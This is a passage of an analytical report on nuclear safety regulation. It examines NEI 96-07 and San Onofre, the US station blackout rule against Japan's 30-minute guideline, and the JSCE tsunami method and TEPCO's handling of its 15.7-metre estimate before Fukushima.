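NEI 96-07 did contain a fault. One sentence allowed a licensee to use a revised method if the results were essentially the same as those of "the previous revision of the same methodology", or of another method the NRC had accepted. The rule requires a comparison with the method in the plant's safety report, which may be several revisions older. Suppose each new version of a program calculates stresses 3 percent lower than the last, and engineers regard results within 3 percent as essentially the same. After five new versions, the calculated stresses are 14 percent lower than the original ones, even though each version passed its comparison with the one before.

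The NRC's staff noticed this only when they reviewed San Onofre, more than fourteen years after endorsing the guide. They decided to add an exception to the endorsement. Edison had quoted the sentence in its evaluations, but the staff concluded that the sentence hadn't caused Edison's mistakes and that correcting it would not have exposed the design flaw. They are convincing about the design flaw. Whether the sentence contributed to the mistakes is harder to judge, because Edison had justified a change of method by comparing results, which is the sort of reasoning the sentence encourages.

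The 14 methods were missing because Edison applied the guide incorrectly. The staff found the guidance on complex changes clear and complete. The rule also requires the licensee to support its decision with a written evaluation.

The design flaw came before either of these. Under NEI 96-07, the licensee first establishes through its own engineering work that a change is safe, then decides whether it needs approval. The eight criteria determine when to involve the NRC and don't test the design, so an owner that trusts a faulty calculation can answer all eight questions honestly and get them wrong. The NRC judged that Edison's real failure was breaking a separate quality assurance rule, which required it to verify the flow and vibration design.

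The same weakness affects the argument over whether licensees may design a change to avoid a review. The guide expressly lets a licensee redesign a project so that it can go ahead without approval, and some critics suspected Edison of doing this. NRC staff saw no safety concern in the practice, because a change that meets none of the eight criteria does not significantly increase the risk. That reasoning depends on the licensee's answers being correct, and a company that wants to avoid months of review has an incentive not to look hard for reasons it needs approval.

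### Digital equipment and the 2026 proposal

NEI later added Appendix D, on digital equipment, to the guide, and the NRC endorsed the appendix with clarifications in 2020. In digital systems, the same software may run in several backup channels, so one error could disable all of them at once. Nobody can measure the likelihood of such an error as they would measure wear in a pump. Under the appendix, the licensee's engineers use the system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating history to judge whether the likelihood is sufficiently low. Their judgement largely decides whether the NRC reviews the system in advance.

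In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed two changes to 10 CFR 50.59 as part of a wider rewrite of the agency's rules. The NRC's slides for a public meeting, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a rule on a different subject as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the president's order.

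The first proposed change would let licensees use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase under the first two criteria is minimal. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the limits. A single change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the estimated frequency of core damage, or one event in two million years of operation. The plant's total would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ a year, or one event in ten thousand years. A plant that starts at half that limit could make about a hundred changes of nearly the maximum size before reaching it. Large early releases of radioactive material would have separate, stricter limits.

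These estimates would probably not have exposed the problem at San Onofre. A risk model needs a failure rate for the tubes, and in 2009 Edison would presumably have taken it from other steam generators, none of which had failed in this way.

Under the second change, licensees could replace some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an approved programme for testing their models and estimating the uncertainty of their results. The NRC would check the programme instead of each model. This might work better than the present rule, which can require an amendment merely because a newer model is more accurate than the one in the safety report. Serious testing might also have exposed the errors in FIT-III. But Edison already had a duty to verify its design, and an approved programme would help only if the licensee were willing to act on bad results.

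The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal, which would require licensees to show that a change preserved adequate safety margins and backup protections. But it noted that the draft guidance gave them few criteria for judging this. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review applications for risk-based amendments. The committee recommended that early audits of what it called "licensee self-approvals" concentrate on these judgements.

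## Station blackout rules in the United States and Japan

Regulators in the United States and Japan had known about station blackout for years, unlike the vibration at San Onofre, which was new to everyone involved. In both countries the industry wrote documents on how to deal with a blackout, but only the United States ended up with a rule.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the pumps that carry the heat away run on alternating current. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators start. If the generators also fail, the plant is in a station blackout. Batteries can still power instruments and valves, and many reactors have a steam-driven pump, but the batteries run down within hours. Unless the operators restore power in time, the fuel overheats and melts.

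### The NRC's research and the 1988 rule

In 1975, researchers on a federal study of reactor accidents concluded that blackouts could account for an important part of the risk at one of the two plants they examined. The industry replied that grids and generators were already reliable enough, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*. The group, a critic of the industry, blames these objections for delaying a rule by more than a decade.

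The NRC made station blackout an "unresolved safety issue" in 1980 and collected its own data. The agency's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (NUREG-1776, 2003) later described this work. The researchers studied more than 10,000 tests and real demands on emergency generators, including more than 100 failures, and records of grid failures going back to 1968. The generators worked about 98 percent of the time, but at 11 of the 78 plants surveyed their average reliability was below 95 percent, and at two of those it was below 90 percent. The NRC staff then estimated how a plant's design, location and operation affected the likelihood that a blackout would damage the core.

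Because the rule would be a backfit, the NRC also had to show that it was worth its cost. After companies objected to the estimates in the 1986 proposal, the staff raised most of the cost items by 20 to 140 percent. The industry supplied the final figures for its own costs.

The NRC issued the rule, 10 CFR 50.63, in June 1988. It requires each plant to keep its core cooled through a blackout of a specified length. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, the length depends on four factors: how many spare emergency power sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose grid power, and how long it would probably take to restore it.

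### The industry's guide

The utilities were writing a guide to the rule while the NRC was still drafting it. *Summary of Meeting with Nuclear Utility Group on Station Blackout* (Serkiz, 1987) records the thirteenth meeting between NRC staff and the utilities' group in just over a year. The only attendees were seven people from the NRC and seven from the utilities' side. The staff had commented on two industry drafts, and the utilities agreed to revise them and produce a single document that the NRC could cite in its own guide.

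The staff also handed over their current draft of the rule, and the two sides agreed on some clarifications. They disagreed about backup equipment that was not safety-related. The utilities saw no need for quality assurance requirements for this equipment, and they also questioned a phrase about maintaining the integrity of the containment building.

The Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), a predecessor of NEI, submitted the combined document in November 1987 as NUMARC 87-00. The NRC accepted it in Regulatory Guide 1.155, *Station Blackout* (1988), describing it as "in large part identical" to the agency's own guidance. A table in the guide matches the two documents section by section, but specifies the NRC's text for quality assurance and the initial testing of new equipment. The NRC kept the requirement on containment and the quality assurance requirements, though the latter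 were less strict than those for safety-related equipment.

The NRC was in a good position to judge the industry's NUMARC 87-00 because its staff could compare it with their own research and with the draft guide the NRC had published in March 1986, before the meetings with the utilities began.

### Working out the hours for one plant

Consider an inland plant with one reactor and two emergency diesel generators, either of which can remove the reactor's heat after shutdown. Regulatory Guide 1.155 gives a formula for how often severe weather will cut such a plant off from the grid:

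f = 0.00013 × snow + 12.5 × tornadoes + 0.012 × storms

Here f is the expected number of losses of grid power per year. Snow is the annual snowfall in inches, tornadoes is the annual number of strong tornadoes per square mile, and storms is the annual number of storms with winds of 75 to 124 miles an hour. (The 12.5 becomes 72.3 if all the power lines follow one route, and a switchyard exposed to salt spray adds a term for hurricanes.)

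Suppose the site gets 80 inches of snow a year, 0.0001 strong tornadoes per square mile and one such storm every ten years. Then f = 0.0104 + 0.00125 + 0.0012 = 0.01285, or one loss of grid power in about 78 years. Suppose too that the plant has fairly independent connections to a reliable grid, that even stronger storms are very rare, and that the licensee has no special arrangements for restoring grid power within two hours of severe weather. The guide then puts the site in the middle one of three groups, P2. For a plant with two generators that needs one of them, the required hours are:

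| Site group | Hours with a 97.5% generator reliability target | Hours with a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (least exposed) | 4 | 4 |
| P2 | 4 | 8 |
| P3 (most exposed) | 8 | 16 |

The licensee can therefore halve the requirement, from eight hours to four, by committing to the higher reliability target. The generators need only have averaged above 95 percent over the last 100 demands, so a licensee whose generators have a record of 96 percent can commit to 97.5. Alternatively, the licensee could arrange to restore grid power within two hours of severe weather, which would move the site to P1.

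Next, the licensee must show that the plant can last that long. Its engineers check the cooling water, the batteries, the compressed air that works some valves, and the temperature in rooms that have lost their ventilation. If the batteries would last only three hours, operators could switch off non-essential equipment, or the licensee could add batteries or a separate charger. The licensee could also install an independent power source that operators can connect within an hour. If tests show that they can connect it within ten minutes, the licensee doesn't have to analyse how the plant would cope without power.

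Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania ended up with a four-hour coping period, a 97.5 percent reliability target for its emergency diesel generators, a new electrical cross-connection and alternate power within 60 minutes. A revised answer in the NRC's files to a question about NUMARC 87-00 allowed some coastal plants in the eight-hour category to plan for four hours if they adopted the guide's procedure for shutting down before a hurricane.

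The method sorts sites by their weather and their grid connections. It has no entry for earthquakes or floods.

### The 1989 dispute over a generic letter

When NRC staff audited some of the licensees' responses to the rule, they found enough problems to draft a generic letter, which the NRC sends to many licensees about a shared problem. According to *Meeting Summary* (Tam, 1989), NUMARC asked the NRC at a meeting on 8 November not to issue the letter, and offered to write to the companies itself, revise its guide and add more questions and answers. The staff praised NUMARC's efforts and stressed that utility executives should hear about the concerns, but made no decision on the request.

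In its comments, NUMARC largely conceded that there was a problem. Some utilities might not have checked that the guide's assumptions held at their plants, some had misapplied its methods, and some had departed from them without telling the NRC. One assumption was that equipment would keep working at up to 120°F. Several licensees told the auditors that this made it unnecessary to assess equipment in the control room and other areas, even though utilities using the guide were supposed to confirm that its assumptions applied to their plants.

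On 21 November, NUMARC sent the NRC its final comments, which now included a requirement to calculate how hot the control room would get but repeated earlier advice that utilities did not have to do "rigorous analyses" to verify the guide's assumptions. NUMARC had also used the guide's narrower wording, which the NRC had already accepted, to resist a staff position that alternate power sources must withstand the failure of any single component. By NUMARC's account, the staff reaffirmed the earlier understanding.

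NUMARC's offer had advantages. NUMARC knew the guide better than anyone, had already taken the findings to its board of utility executives, and proposed to cover problems that the draft letter had missed. It also planned to tell companies to re-examine what they had sent the NRC. But under its proposal, licensees would have heard what the audits had found from their own association, rather than from the NRC in a generic letter to every licensee. NUMARC did ask the NRC to agree to the content first.

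### What the rule achieved

The NRC expected 39 plants to need modifications, but 72 of 108 made them. All 108 established procedures, trained staff and could cope with a blackout for either four or eight hours. The NRC reviewed every licensee's response, inspected eight sites and found only minor weaknesses there. NRC staff then decided that no more team inspections were needed.

Before the rule, the NRC had estimated the average risk of core damage from a blackout at 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year, or about one in 24,000. It expected the rule to reduce this risk to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and later calculated that it had fallen to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. The number of plants that added equipment suggests much of the improvement was real. The size of the improvement is less certain because the later figure came from the licensees' own risk studies. At eight plants, those studies may have understated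 how often the plant would lose grid power by a factor of 2 to 39.

The rule cost about $237 million, nearly four times the expected $61.5 million. About $174 million went to 19 additional power supplies that the NRC had not anticipated. Licensees had their own reasons to buy them, since an extra supply could let them service a generator for longer while the reactor was running. The NRC valued this benefit at $50 million. After subtracting that from the cost, it calculated that the rule had averted 954 person-rem (the total radiation dose across everyone exposed) per million dollars. It had expected 2,400, within a range of 700 to 5,000. In 1997, NRC staff had used a different method and arrived at only 211.

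The strongest evidence for the rule comes from Turkey Point in Florida, where the licensee had added two safety-related generators because of it. Hurricane Andrew hit the plant in August 1992. Water damage to switchgear made five older backup generators unavailable, and one of the plant's two original safety-related generators later stopped for two and a half hours. Without the new generators, the other original one would have had to carry 19 percent more than its rated load. The NRC thought it would most likely have failed unless operators had quickly reduced the load. If it had failed, the plant would have had no alternating current until operators restarted the stopped generator.

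Plants did less well at meeting their commitments on generator reliability. Of the 44 operating plants that had committed to 97.5 percent, about 36 met the target if the time generators spent out of service for maintenance while the reactor was running is excluded, but only eight did if it is included. The lower number is the better guide to what would happen in an emergency, because a generator can't start while it is disassembled for maintenance. The NRC estimated that at about 60 plants, a fall in reliability from 97.5 to 95 percent could add at least 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the risk of core damage, about a third of the average reduction in risk from the rule.

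Inspectors had also been using an industry test that the NRC had never endorsed. In a 1991 revision of NUMARC 87-00, the industry set "trigger values", failure counts that indicated when a generator was missing its reliability target. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards convinced the staff that staying below these counts was poor evidence of high reliability. A generator that works only 90 percent of the time still has a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 tests without a failure. The staff added a warning to a regulatory guide in 1993, but other wording in the same guide seemed to allow the method. Licensees kept using the trigger values, and the NRC's inspection documents included them. The agency removed the values from the relevant inspection procedure only after the review for NUREG-1776.

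### Japan's 30-minute guideline

Guideline 27 in the 1990 reactor design guide from Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) required plants to shut down and cool safely in a short blackout, but a note to it said that "no particular considerations are necessary" for a long one, because companies could expect to repair the power lines or the emergency supply. The Japan Times reported that a spokesman called the guidelines non-binding, but Kenzo Miya, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, told the newspaper that utilities had to follow them strictly to get permission to build a plant.

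In practice, "short" meant about 30 minutes. Miyasaka (2021), a former employee of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, notes in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* that the NSC had carried the provision over unchanged from its 1977 guide.

The Japanese industry knew what the American regulators were doing. After the NRC staff released a draft rule in 1985, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, assessed typical Japanese boiling water reactors against it with the manufacturers Toshiba and Hitachi. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents and Expansion*, a chapter of the Japanese government Investigation Committee's final report on the Fukushima accident, gives the results. The American draft would have required the reactors to withstand a station blackout for four hours, and they could last about eight. TEPCO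 told the committee that it had explained this to the ministry in February 1986.

In 1991 the NSC set up a working group on blackouts. It had five experts, and staff from TEPCO and Kansai Electric Power Company also took part. In October 1992, its secretariat sent the utilities a questionnaire asking them to "write the reason why there is no problem" with the 30-minute assumption, now or in the future. In brackets, the secretariat explained that this meant saying why nobody needed to consider longer blackouts. The Japan Times translated the request as "write a composition".

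Kansai Electric replied in November that it was not possible to establish a firm basis for the 30 minutes, although it said the risk was extremely low and did not belong in the guideline. TEPCO answered that the assumption was acceptable as long as safety margins did not shrink. It argued that blackouts contributed little to the risk of core damage in Japan because the grid and the generators were so reliable. It added that Japanese plants could last at least five hours, more than the four the American guide would require.

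The group's report of June 1993 reached much the same conclusion, and the guideline stayed the same. The Investigation Committee found that utilities had drafted several parts of the report, including those on plant design and countermeasures, while the secretariat wrote the conclusion. TEPCO's reasoning appeared in similar but not identical words. The committee accepted that the group might have used this reasoning only as a reference and made its own judgement, but still called the request inappropriate for a regulatory body.

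According to Miyasaka, the group's report did note that the United States and France had rules for long blackouts, and it called for operator training and a study of the risk at each plant. He writes that these recommendations were "completely forgotten".

The NSC released the working group's papers on 4 June 2012, almost ten months after deciding to publish the records of its past meetings. An official said the secretariat had forgotten the papers and had not meant to hide anything. The NSC's chairman, Haruki Madarame, apologized for the power companies' part in the drafting.

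### One argument, two responses

American companies had once argued, as TEPCO did, that power supplies were reliable enough and a new rule was unnecessary. The NRC checked this claim against its records of grid failures and generator tests, and decided that some plants were not reliable enough. By the time NUMARC submitted its guide, the only remaining dispute was over how to comply. In Japan, the secretariat asked the utilities to justify a decision the NSC had already made, and worded the request in a way that left little room for a different answer.

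Japan had a case for keeping its old guideline. The working group had evidence that Japanese power supplies failed less often than American ones, and it compared typical plants with the American requirements. Even an NSC with no commitment to the guideline might have kept it on that evidence. But Kansai Electric had told the secretariat that the 30-minute figure had no firm basis, which should have prompted questions about where the figure came from. If plants could really last five to eight hours, a four-hour requirement would have cost the utilities very little and given inspectors something to check.

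The parliamentary inquiry later used the episode in its case for regulatory capture. It fits Carpenter and Moss's definition imperfectly, because the regulator asked for the argument. The utilities may have created the expectation behind the request, but the questionnaire is better evidence that the NSC's staff did not want to reopen the question than that TEPCO stopped them from doing so.

### Would the American rule have helped at Fukushima?

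On 11 March 2011, the earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi's connection to the grid, and the tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Grid power did not return to the damaged reactors for more than a week.

A four-hour requirement would have made little direct difference, because TEPCO's operating procedures already assumed that the batteries would last ten hours at Unit 1 and eight at Units 2 to 4. Even 16 hours, the top of the American scale, would have been far too short. At Units 1 and 2, the flood disabled the batteries as well, so their capacity did not matter.

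An extra power source might have helped, depending on where TEPCO put it. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived the flood and kept Units 5 and 6 cool. But TEPCO would not have needed another generator to comply with the rule, because its plants could already cope with a blackout for more than four hours. The American guide required that no single weather event or equipment failure could disable an alternate source together with the plant's other supplies. This requirement did not cover tsunamis, and a new generator next to the old ones would probably have flooded too. The operators would also have needed working switchgear to connect it, and the tsunami damaged much of the switchgear.

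Both countries considered too narrow a range of events. The Investigation Committee found that the Japanese working group never discussed blackouts caused by external events. The NRC considered snow, hurricanes and tornadoes, but not earthquakes or floods. It made this mistake despite good independent research, because its researchers had relied heavily on records of past power failures, which contained little information about a disaster that no American plant had experienced.

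A rule could still have helped indirectly, by giving the regulator a number to revise when new evidence came in. France already had requirements for long blackouts when a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in December 1999. Afterwards, Miyasaka writes, the French utility EDF extended the blackouts in its scenarios from one day to three and strengthened its flood defences. Japan had no such requirement to extend. The United States had one, but the NRC began work on a rule for blackouts of indefinite length only after Fukushima and published the basis for it in July 2013. The 1988 guide is still in force, and NRC staff reported no known technical or regulatory issues with it in the *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* of June 2026.

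## Japan's 2002 method for estimating tsunami height at nuclear plants

The tsunami that caused the blackout at Fukushima Daiichi was much higher than the plant was designed to withstand. TEPCO had calculated the design height with a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional and academic society. No law required companies to use this method, but it had become standard for Japanese nuclear plants.

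### A rule without a height

Japanese rules required protection against tsunamis but did not specify what height to plan for. In 2006, Ordinance 62 required operators to take protective measures if expected natural events, including tsunamis, might endanger a reactor, according to the text quoted in a document from the science ministry, MEXT (2026). The NSC's 1990 design guide said only that designers should consider tsunamis and did not require them to calculate the height by computer simulation, according to JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). Companies set the height for each site based on the largest recorded tsunami and the active faults on the nearby seabed.

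After a tsunami struck south-west Hokkaido in 1993, seven ministries and agencies wrote a guide telling coastal planners to consider the largest tsunami they could reasonably suppose, as well as the largest on record. Nuclear plants had no standard method for doing this. *Present State of Approaches for Ensuring Safety against Tsunami*, by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), gives the guide and the lack of a standard method as the two reasons the society set up a Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee in 1999. The subcommittee published its method in February 2002.

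TEPCO recalculated tsunami heights for its plants and reported them in March 2002 to the regulator, NISA, which accepted the results. The Japan Electric Association, an industry standards body, later based the tsunami chapter of its design guidelines on the method.

### How the method works

Before estimating a future tsunami, engineers test their computer model on past ones. They represent a past earthquake as slip on a rectangular fault, simulate the wave, and use two numbers to compare the calculated heights with those recorded along the coast. K is the average ratio of recorded to calculated heights (a geometric mean) and should be between 0.95 and 1.05. κ measures the scatter around that average and should be below 1.45. A model could therefore pass with K at 1 and κ at 1.44. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one recorded height in six would be at least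 44 percent above the calculated one.

The engineers next divide the sea floor into zones, taking into account where each type of earthquake has occurred. In each zone they assume an earthquake at least as large as the biggest one on record there. They may assume a larger one, but the method does not require it. JSCE reasoned that on coasts with repeated earthquakes, the largest one in each zone "would have already occurred".

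They then vary the fault's position, depth and angles within reasonable limits, such as one standard deviation of the values from past earthquakes, and run the simulation many times. The design water level is the highest simulated wave at the site plus the average high tide.

The last step is to compare the results with past tsunamis. The design height has to exceed every recorded or calculated height of a past tsunami at the site, and the simulated waves along the nearby coast have to exceed the heights recorded there. Engineers can leave out past tsunamis that have no recorded heights nearby, so the check is easiest to pass on coasts with few records.

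According to JSCE, the method gave heights about twice those of historical tsunamis on average. But engineers did not have to vary the earthquake's magnitude. JSCE wrote that varying the other factors indirectly accounted for uncertainty about the magnitude. The method also added no safety margin to the highest wave.

### The limit on earthquakes off Fukushima

An appendix to the method gives a model fault for each zone along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. Three of them matter most for Fukushima Daiichi:

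| Earthquake | Length × width (km) | Slip (m) | Seismic moment (10²⁰ N·m) | Largest magnitude on record in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1896, near the trench to the north | 210 × 50 | 9.7 | 35.6 | 8.3 |
| 1938, off Fukushima | 100 × 60 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 1677, near the trench to the south | 200 × 50 | 6.5 | 22.8 | 8.2 |

The seismic moment M₀ measures the physical size of an earthquake. It is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the fault's length, width and slip. For the 1896 earthquake, that is 3.5 × 10¹⁰ × 210,000 × 50,000 × 9.7, or about 3.56 × 10²¹ newton-metres. The magnitude M then follows from this equation:

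log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 M + 9.1

The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so small differences in magnitude represent large differences in size. The method's standard assumption for the zone off Fukushima was magnitude 7.9, the largest earthquake it required engineers to consider there. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, so its seismic moment was about 45 times as large (10 to the power of 1.5 × 1.1).

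JSCE also included a quick formula for the typical height of a tsunami on the worst-hit stretch of Pacific coast:

log₁₀ H = 0.5 M − 3.3

The formula gives a tsunami height of 4.5 metres for magnitude 7.9, 7.1 metres for 8.3 and 15.8 metres for 9.0. It ignores the depth of the sea and the shape of the coast, and JSCE recommended it only for narrowing down the candidates before a full simulation. Still, anyone who entered a magnitude of 9 would have seen that the plant had a problem.

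The government's Investigation Committee reported that the seismologists it interviewed largely agreed that nobody had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench. Many accepted a theory that such earthquakes happen where the sinking plate is young and light, as off Chile and Alaska. For the zone closer to land off Fukushima, they expected about magnitude 7.5 at most, based on four centuries of records.

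Four centuries is a short record for finding the largest earthquake a zone can produce. Suppose a giant earthquake strikes a zone at random, once in 1,000 years on average. The chance that a 400-year record contains none is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. An engineer who took the largest recorded earthquake as the limit would probably set the limit too low.

The zones caused a further difficulty. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) gives the source area of the 2011 earthquake as about 200 by 500 kilometres. That is nearly 17 times the area of the 1938 model fault and much longer than any single fault in the appendix. The 2002 method could represent a rupture across several zones, but it did not call for this along the Japan Trench. For the Nankai Trough, off south-west Japan, it called for trying different combinations of fault segments, because historical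 earthquakes there had broken several at once.

### The forecast of July 2002

On 31 July 2002, five months after JSCE published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued a long-term forecast for the Japan Trench. The forecast covered tsunami earthquakes, such as the 1896 earthquake, in which the fault slips slowly close to the trench and raises a much larger wave than the shaking would suggest. The Headquarters said that another, of about magnitude 8, could happen anywhere along the trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso in the south, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

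The forecast was based on three such earthquakes in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. At that rate, an average of one every 133 years, the chance of another somewhere along the trench within 30 years was 1 − e^(−30/133), or 20 percent. Each would break only about a quarter of the trench's length, so the chance for any particular stretch was about 6 percent.

Critics objected at once. One wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee on 8 August, according to another document from MEXT (2026). The writer argued that the 1611 earthquake might have been of a different type and asked whether the committee had re-examined the original records. Without that earthquake, the 20 percent forecast would fall to about 14 percent. The writer also wanted the committee to state that this forecast was far less certain than its earlier ones, and warned against putting the result straight into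 national hazard maps. The chairman replied on 21 August that he stood by the classification of the 1611 earthquake, but he acknowledged the uncertainty and promised to consider how to express it.

The Cabinet Office's disaster management division had already asked for a warning in the preface about the limits of the data. Seismologists were also divided over the forecast. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a prominent supporter, argued that the historical record was too short to rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Others thought these earthquakes happened only in particular places.

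The government's Central Disaster Management Council sided with the scientists who were cautious about the forecast, which made its plans for the coast less protective. Its expert panel met 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006. The council's secretariat proposed planning for the types of earthquake that had already struck each area, and the panel's report left out the tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. This is important evidence that the power industry was not alone in ignoring the forecast.

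Evidence in later lawsuits showed that in August 2002 NISA officials asked TEPCO to calculate the effect of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO's representative resisted, and NISA did not insist. The calculation needed only a model fault that JSCE had already published, placed at a location consistent with the government's forecast.

### TEPCO's calculation of 15.7 metres

TEPCO finally had the calculation done in 2008, after NISA told all operators to re-check their plants against a revised seismic guide. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* describes what happened inside the company, largely from evidence that emerged in court between 2017 and 2019. TEPCO's civil engineering group decided around December 2007 to adopt the forecast. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary, Tokyo Electric Power Services, calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10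 metres above the reference level.

The engineers had moved the 1896 source south and placed it off Fukushima. This replaced the 1938 model fault with one that had about five times the seismic moment and four times the slip. The rest of the method stayed the same. The table shows how the result compares with the plant's earlier and later design heights, all measured from the local reference level:

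| Year | Basis | Height (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest level recorded at a nearby port in the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 |
| 2008 | JSCE method with the 1896 source off Fukushima; not adopted | 15.7 |
| 2009 | JSCE method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | Actual flood level around Units 1 to 4 | about 11.5–15.5 |

The 2008 figure was very close to the 2011 water level, but partly by luck. The calculation assumed a much smaller earthquake in a different place, and the simulated wave was highest at the southern end of the site.

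The engineers began to study an offshore breakwater and a sea wall on the site, but their superiors had doubts. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in the department, told prosecutors he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought it unrealistic to prepare for such a wave. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided that the company would ask JSCE to study the forecast and would keep the existing design height until JSCE answered.

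Makoto Takao, who managed the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected JSCE's research to confirm that a tsunami of some size would occur, because he knew of no technical grounds for rejecting the forecast. Toshiaki Sakai, another manager in the group, saw the decision as "buying time". In 2009 the group proposed forming a team from several departments to plan countermeasures, but the company turned that down too.

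TEPCO had a reasonable case for consulting JSCE, since seismologists disagreed and a sea wall would have been expensive. The flaw in the decision was that TEPCO did nothing to protect the plant in the meantime. It could have made the generator and switchgear rooms watertight, or put spare equipment on higher ground, without knowing exactly how high a tsunami would be.

JSCE was also working on a method for estimating the probability of tsunamis of different heights. It used a logic tree, which gives weights to competing assumptions, and included both views of where tsunami earthquakes could happen. TEPCO applied it to Fukushima Daiichi and estimated the probability that a tsunami would exceed the design height at roughly 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 10,000 years. It concluded that the risk to the reactor cores was not high. A wave slightly above the design height would not necessarily damage a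 core, but the estimated probability was more than twice the average risk of core damage that the NRC had estimated for blackouts before its 1988 rule.

NISA could not consider any of this because TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre result to it until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

### Who wrote the method and who paid

The English edition of the method lists 51 people but not their employers. The parliamentary inquiry (NAIIC) counted 30 members and secretaries as of March 2001. Seventeen of them came from the industry: 13 worked for power companies, three for the Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry, which the utilities fund, and one for a utility's subsidiary. The power companies also paid the full cost of the research, about 184 million yen, and the 13.5 million yen that JSCE received for reviewing the method.

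Three of the 51 names appear in JSCE's *Nuclear Civil Engineering Committee Membership List* (2013) as employees of the Shikoku, Kyushu and Kansai power companies. JSCE's *Committee Composition* (2012) lists another at Tokyo Electric Power Services, the firm that calculated the 15.7-metre tsunami height. The academics included some of Japan's leading tsunami researchers. Nobuo Shuto chaired the subcommittee, and Fumihiko Imamura of Tohoku University and Kenji Satake, later of the University of Tokyo, were members.

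NAIIC objected that the industry had been deeply involved in an opaque process, and that NISA had used the method as a standard without examining it closely. NAIIC saw this as part of a wider pattern of regulatory capture.

JSCE had already answered similar criticism in the press. Its president, Sakata (2011), acknowledged in *On the Report "Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants"* that many members came from power companies, but said they took part as experts in plant safety who knew which figures designers needed. He complained that the critics had looked only at the membership and ignored the report's content. He argued that the report was an objective account of how to calculate a tsunami and left no room for anyone's interests.

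The method deserves some of this defence. It required engineers to consider earthquakes that did not exactly match any that had happened, and to test many versions of each. The NRC cited it in 2009 and the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2011. The low limit off Fukushima also matched what most seismologists believed, so a committee with no utility employees might well have chosen it.

Sakata went too far, however, when he ruled out any influence from interests. The equations for a wave crossing the sea are objective, but the choice of zones, the limit on magnitude and the lack of a margin were matters of judgement, and each affected how much the utilities would have to spend. A company that expects to pay for a higher wall has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible numbers. The industry held 17 of the committee's 30 seats, so the committee would struggle to meet the American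 balance requirement for consensus standards.

The later actions of two members complicate the argument about bias. Sakai and Takao, TEPCO engineers on the 2002 list, were among those who wanted to act on the 15.7-metre result in 2008, but managers above them resisted. Their knowledge of the method probably helped them see how serious the result was. Committee members' employers can show a conflict of interest, but they are a poor guide to what each expert will conclude.

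NISA's part is harder to defend. It noticed that a government forecast contradicted an assumption in a method it had accepted five months earlier, but it gave way instead of insisting on seeing what difference that made. Insisting would not have required it to predict a magnitude 9 earthquake.

JSCE has since introduced a check for conflicts of interest. JSCE's undated *Results of the Secretaries' Preliminary Review* describes one such check, made when 11 companies were commissioning further tsunami research. The reviewers counted members from those companies and the utilities' research institute, along with consultants and builders who might win related work, and confirmed that together they made up no more than half of the committee. Utility employees remain on the committee. JSCE's *Members and Regular Participants* (2025) lists Kaneto, who is still at TEPCO.

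### What the courts decided

The chairman of NAIIC wrote in its executive summary that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". A 2012 report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, also called it preventable. Japan's courts had to decide narrower questions.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, three to one, that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. Three of the four earlier high court judgments had ruled that it did. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the forecast, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to match the 2008 calculation, mainly to block water from the south-east. It concluded that this wall would probably not have prevented the accident, because the 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one forecast and its wave also came over the eastern side of the site.

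The majority decided the case on causation and did not rule on whether the government should have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site. Its reasoning also depends on the assumption that TEPCO would have relied on a wall alone. Justice Mamoru Miura, who dissented, thought the government should have required watertight buildings as well. His objection is strong because watertight doors work whichever side the water comes from.

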